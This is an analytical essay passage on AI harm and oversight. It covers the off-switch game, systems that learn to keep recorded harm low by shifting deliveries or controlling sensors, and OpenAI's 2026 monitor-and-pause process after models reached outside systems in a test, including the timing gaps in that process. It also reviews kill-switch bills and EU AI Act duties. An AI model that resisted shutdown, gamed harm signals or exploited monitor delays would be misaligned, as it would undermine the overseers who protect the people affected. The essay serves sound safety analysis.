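Halting deliveries to farmers harms them if the default is that deliveries continue, but only withholds a benefit if the default is no deliveries. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think people can reasonably disagree about the default, and that a definition of harm should make the disagreement explicit. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

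Their definition uses a default level of well-being rather than a default action. A doctor may follow the clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm under the method of Richens and colleagues, because the doctor took that action. Measured against a default level of well-being, the patient was harmed.

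Beckers and colleagues also want to account for harm that would have happened anyway. They imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Most people would say that the drone still harmed the refugees. A comparison group can't detect this kind of harm. If a farmworker falls ill from the distributor's pesticide in a district where a rival's product would have poisoned him, the district has no excess cases. Finding no harm is arguably right when deciding whether to halt, since a halt wouldn't have helped him, but it would be wrong in a lawsuit.

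In a third example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds. The driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the car had a good justification for harming Bob. But Bob claims he could have avoided both collisions if the car had warned him. Whether the harm was justified then depends on which options the manufacturer gave the car. A correction loop is also limited by the options it is given. A distributor that can only halt or continue will never find that a wider buffer zone would have been better than either.

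Richens and colleagues reply that this rival definition sometimes implies harm where there is none, and that it can't handle a problem like the aripiprazole dose, where the possible actions and outcomes form a continuous range. For a distributor that has to act every week, a measure it can calculate is probably more useful, provided that people choose the default and can challenge it.

### The off-switch game

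A system could calculate all this correctly and still resist being stopped if stopping interfered with its objective. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a machine has reason to let people switch it off. In their *off-switch game*, a robot aims to do what a person values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

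Suppose the pesticide distributor calculates an 80% chance that a delivery will do good worth 10 and a 20% chance that it will do harm worth 20. Delivering at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off has a value of 0. If a person who knows whether the delivery is harmful decides, only a beneficial delivery goes ahead, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The system therefore does better by its own objective if it doesn't disable its off switch.

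This holds only if the system is uncertain enough and the person is reliable enough. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, whether the delivery is good or bad, asking is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than delivering at once is worth when e is below a third. If the system is 99% sure that the delivery is good, asking is better only if the person errs less than 2% of the time. The system therefore loses its incentive to accept a halt as it grows more confident, whether or not it is right.

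The main criticism of the off-switch game is that a system may ignore an instruction to shut down if programmers make mistakes in its model of human values, as Ryan Carey showed in 2018. A distributor that receives no reports from districts without clinics might become very sure that its product is safe there, and so have the least reason to accept a halt in the districts it knows least about. The game is still useful as an argument for building doubt into a system. But an operator shouldn't rely on the system's own calculation to keep the switch working, and should put the switch where the system can't change it.

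### Learning to satisfy the sensors

A system that never resists a halt can still prevent one by keeping the harm signal low. Suppose the pesticide makes 40 people ill each month in districts where a visiting nurse helps clinics record half the cases. If the distributor moves those deliveries to districts that record a quarter, just as many people fall ill, but the recorded count drops from 20 to 10. Software that learned to minimise recorded poisonings would favour such moves even if nobody intended it to. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update kept the harm signal low in the company's user test in much the same way.

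AI safety researchers have sketched where this could lead in a much more automated economy. In one scenario from 2021, people no longer understand what their automated factories, investment advisers and defences are doing, so they judge them by results. At first the failures are easy to fix. When a financial adviser's good returns turn out to come from fraud, people start penalising any fraud they discover later. They add cameras, then auditors, then more auditors to check the first ones. Each repair works, and the systems become very good at avoiding anything that would lead to a report of trouble. Eventually the systems control the sensors too, and the reports stay good even after people have lost control.

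The scenario assumes that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) is harder, and society more competent, than its author expected. But the mechanism doesn't require a superintelligent system. People fix only the failures they eventually notice, so training can leave the rest in place.

The distributor could defend against the simple version by having an independent agency test the blood of a random sample of farmworkers in every district and keep the results out of the software's training data. Because the software couldn't affect who was tested, moving deliveries wouldn't hide the poisonings. This works as long as people understand the system well enough to know which measurements it can influence.

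### Can feedback make up for an imperfect design?

Some researchers draw a hopeful lesson from control engineering. Spacecraft reach Mars by measuring their position and correcting their course on the way, because tiny errors at launch would otherwise grow into misses of millions of kilometres. By the same reasoning, developers may not have to give an advanced AI exactly the right values at the start, even if it will go on learning or help to design its successors. They could begin with a reasonably good system, test it often and retrain it whenever it drifts. Feedback also doesn't require a complete theory of the system, just as a thermostat can control a room's temperature without a model of how air moves.

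The argument comes with conditions. Developers need measurements that cover the ways the system could go wrong, adjustments that reliably push it in the right direction, and a target precise enough for them to tell when it has drifted. They also need short delays. Suppose the right dose of a pesticide is 20 grams per hectare and the distributor is using 21. Health data reveal the error exactly, but four weeks late. If the distributor subtracts the full reported error every week, it keeps cutting for weeks after the dose is right. The dose falls to 16 grams in the fifth week and climbs to 34 in the thirteenth. In general,

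next week's error = this week's error − k × (error d weeks ago)

With no delay, the errors die out for any k between 0 and 2. With a four-week delay, k has to be below about 0.35, and with a 15-week delay, below about 0.1. Slow feedback can still work, but only with small corrections, and a fast-growing harm may increase faster than those corrections can reduce it.

Unlike rocket engineers, developers can pause an AI after each round of training for as long as their tests take. This removes most of the delay if the harm shows up in tests and competitors don't make pausing too expensive.

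The opposing argument is that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would have more side effects than anyone, including the AI itself, could model. Some would change the AI and its surroundings. Over time, much as in evolution, the changes that helped its machinery persist and spread would prevail over whatever its designers intended. On this view, keeping such an AI safe would take more control than any system could have, so people should not build one.

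Critics dispute that last premise, replying that small errors don't have to add up. Engineers keep failure rates low in very complicated systems by adding backups and staying well within limits, they argue, and a more intelligent system should be better at this. One critic asked whether the claimed proof needs infinite time, which would give it little practical importance. Defenders say it doesn't. They also point to the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight in 2024 despite the inspection procedures of both the company and its regulator. They add that aircraft, unlike an AI that keeps learning, don't change their own design after delivery.

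The defenders have shown that control systems fail in places nobody thought to look, and the history of pesticides and social media supports them. But they haven't shown that the failures must accumulate faster than people can find and fix them. The other side's rocket comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Engineers know where Mars is and can measure the distance to it, but they have no comparable way to measure how far an AI has drifted from what people want.

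*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a more capable AI will fix only what it regards as flaws. A murderer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may become more dangerous rather than kinder. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to start caring. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI editing itself could even remove good motives that its developers had managed to instil.

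The argument concerns future systems that can freely rewrite themselves. No pesticide software could do that, but the point applies on a small scale. A distributor built to treat recorded poisonings as its only fault will get better at reducing recorded poisonings. The argument doesn't show that an AI's standard must be bad, since that depends on how well its training worked, but it does show that greater intelligence won't supply a good standard by itself.

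### How OpenAI pauses its own models

These arguments became more practical in July 2026, when OpenAI models reached outside computer systems without permission during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's changes. Automated monitors now watch its more capable models during training and testing with tools. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

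So uncertainty leads to a halt. Under the expected-loss rule, pausing while still 95% sure of a false alarm makes sense only if H is at least 19 times S. That seems reasonable for a training run, which can usually resume from where it stopped. The half hour is harder to defend, because Knight Capital's faulty router, at an even rate, would have lost about $300 million in that time. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so a fast system could act for an hour before anyone stopped it.

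The company apparently wants to shorten this. In a letter to members of Congress dated 2 September, it said it was working towards monitors that can shut down activity on their own when a problem is serious enough, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI had already described a monitor for long sessions in which a model works largely alone. It pauses the work and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. Leaving the restart to a person makes sense because halting and restarting need different amounts of evidence.

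OpenAI's restart after July was slow. OpenAI immediately paused a broad class of research work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each job separately. A month later, a significant number of jobs were still paused. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before each move from research to use by staff and then to public release. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

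All these monitors look for kinds of behaviour that someone has already thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can find others by studying how users respond and working out what the deployed model did wrong. This could reveal harms nobody had listed in advance, as volunteered reports do for vaccines, but it would probably miss harms that users enjoy, such as flattery.

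A model's own judgement is a poor substitute for such monitoring. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in several security tests, its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A system that mistakes real people for part of a simulation will set H to zero and will not stop in response to any alarm.

### Proposals for a government shutdown order

The July incident also prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House that month. It would require large developers to remain able to slow, restrict or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that an order would have to be proportionate. Officials could first have a company limit access or disable one capability, and could require it to roll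 back services that depend on the model to an earlier version. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, as the EPA's order against DCPA did.

Some of the bill's triggers concern behaviour, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding from monitors, which can be detected before anyone is hurt. Another trigger is unintended conduct by an AI that has caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. For slow harms, that trigger would come very late, because someone would first have to establish the cause, which is often the slowest step. The expected-loss rule would have required a halt long before then.

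The bill is also narrow. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year, so it would leave out most software that distributes pesticide or doses insulin. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach began in such a test. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the session.

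Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might also settle for meeting the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". That second worry applies to all safety rules. His doubt about speed is stronger, because a company's own staff can usually act faster than the government can get an order through several officials, though a legal power matters more when the company doesn't want to stop.

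In November a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants developers to show they can shut down their models, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate every order and update its safety guidance. The recommendations aren't binding and would need the legislature's approval.

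Finding the least restrictive measure can be hard in an emergency. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that people can intervene at many levels, from blocking one internet address to cutting the power to a data centre. A broad measure stops more kinds of incident but disrupts more bystanders. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company may only need to block that user's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several companies may have to act together. Before giving an order, officials have to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it, who controls that measure and how they will check that it worked. The last two questions can be answered in advance for any system. The pesticide distributor, for example,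 could keep a list of who can stop each delivery and test it every season.

### Oversight duties in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is already law but doesn't yet apply. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The system must then stop in a safe state, which for an insulin pump can't simply mean delivering no insulin.

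Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. If an organisation that uses the system has reason to think it may be dangerous, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the maker. It doesn't have to prove the cause first, so the law allows a halt on suspicion, as the expected-loss rule does. Under Article 73, the maker must report a serious incident once a causal link is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. Article 15 addresses performativity by requiring makers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

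These duties were due to begin in August 2026. National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, most of the duties probably wouldn't apply to the pesticide distributor, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and critical infrastructure but not farming.
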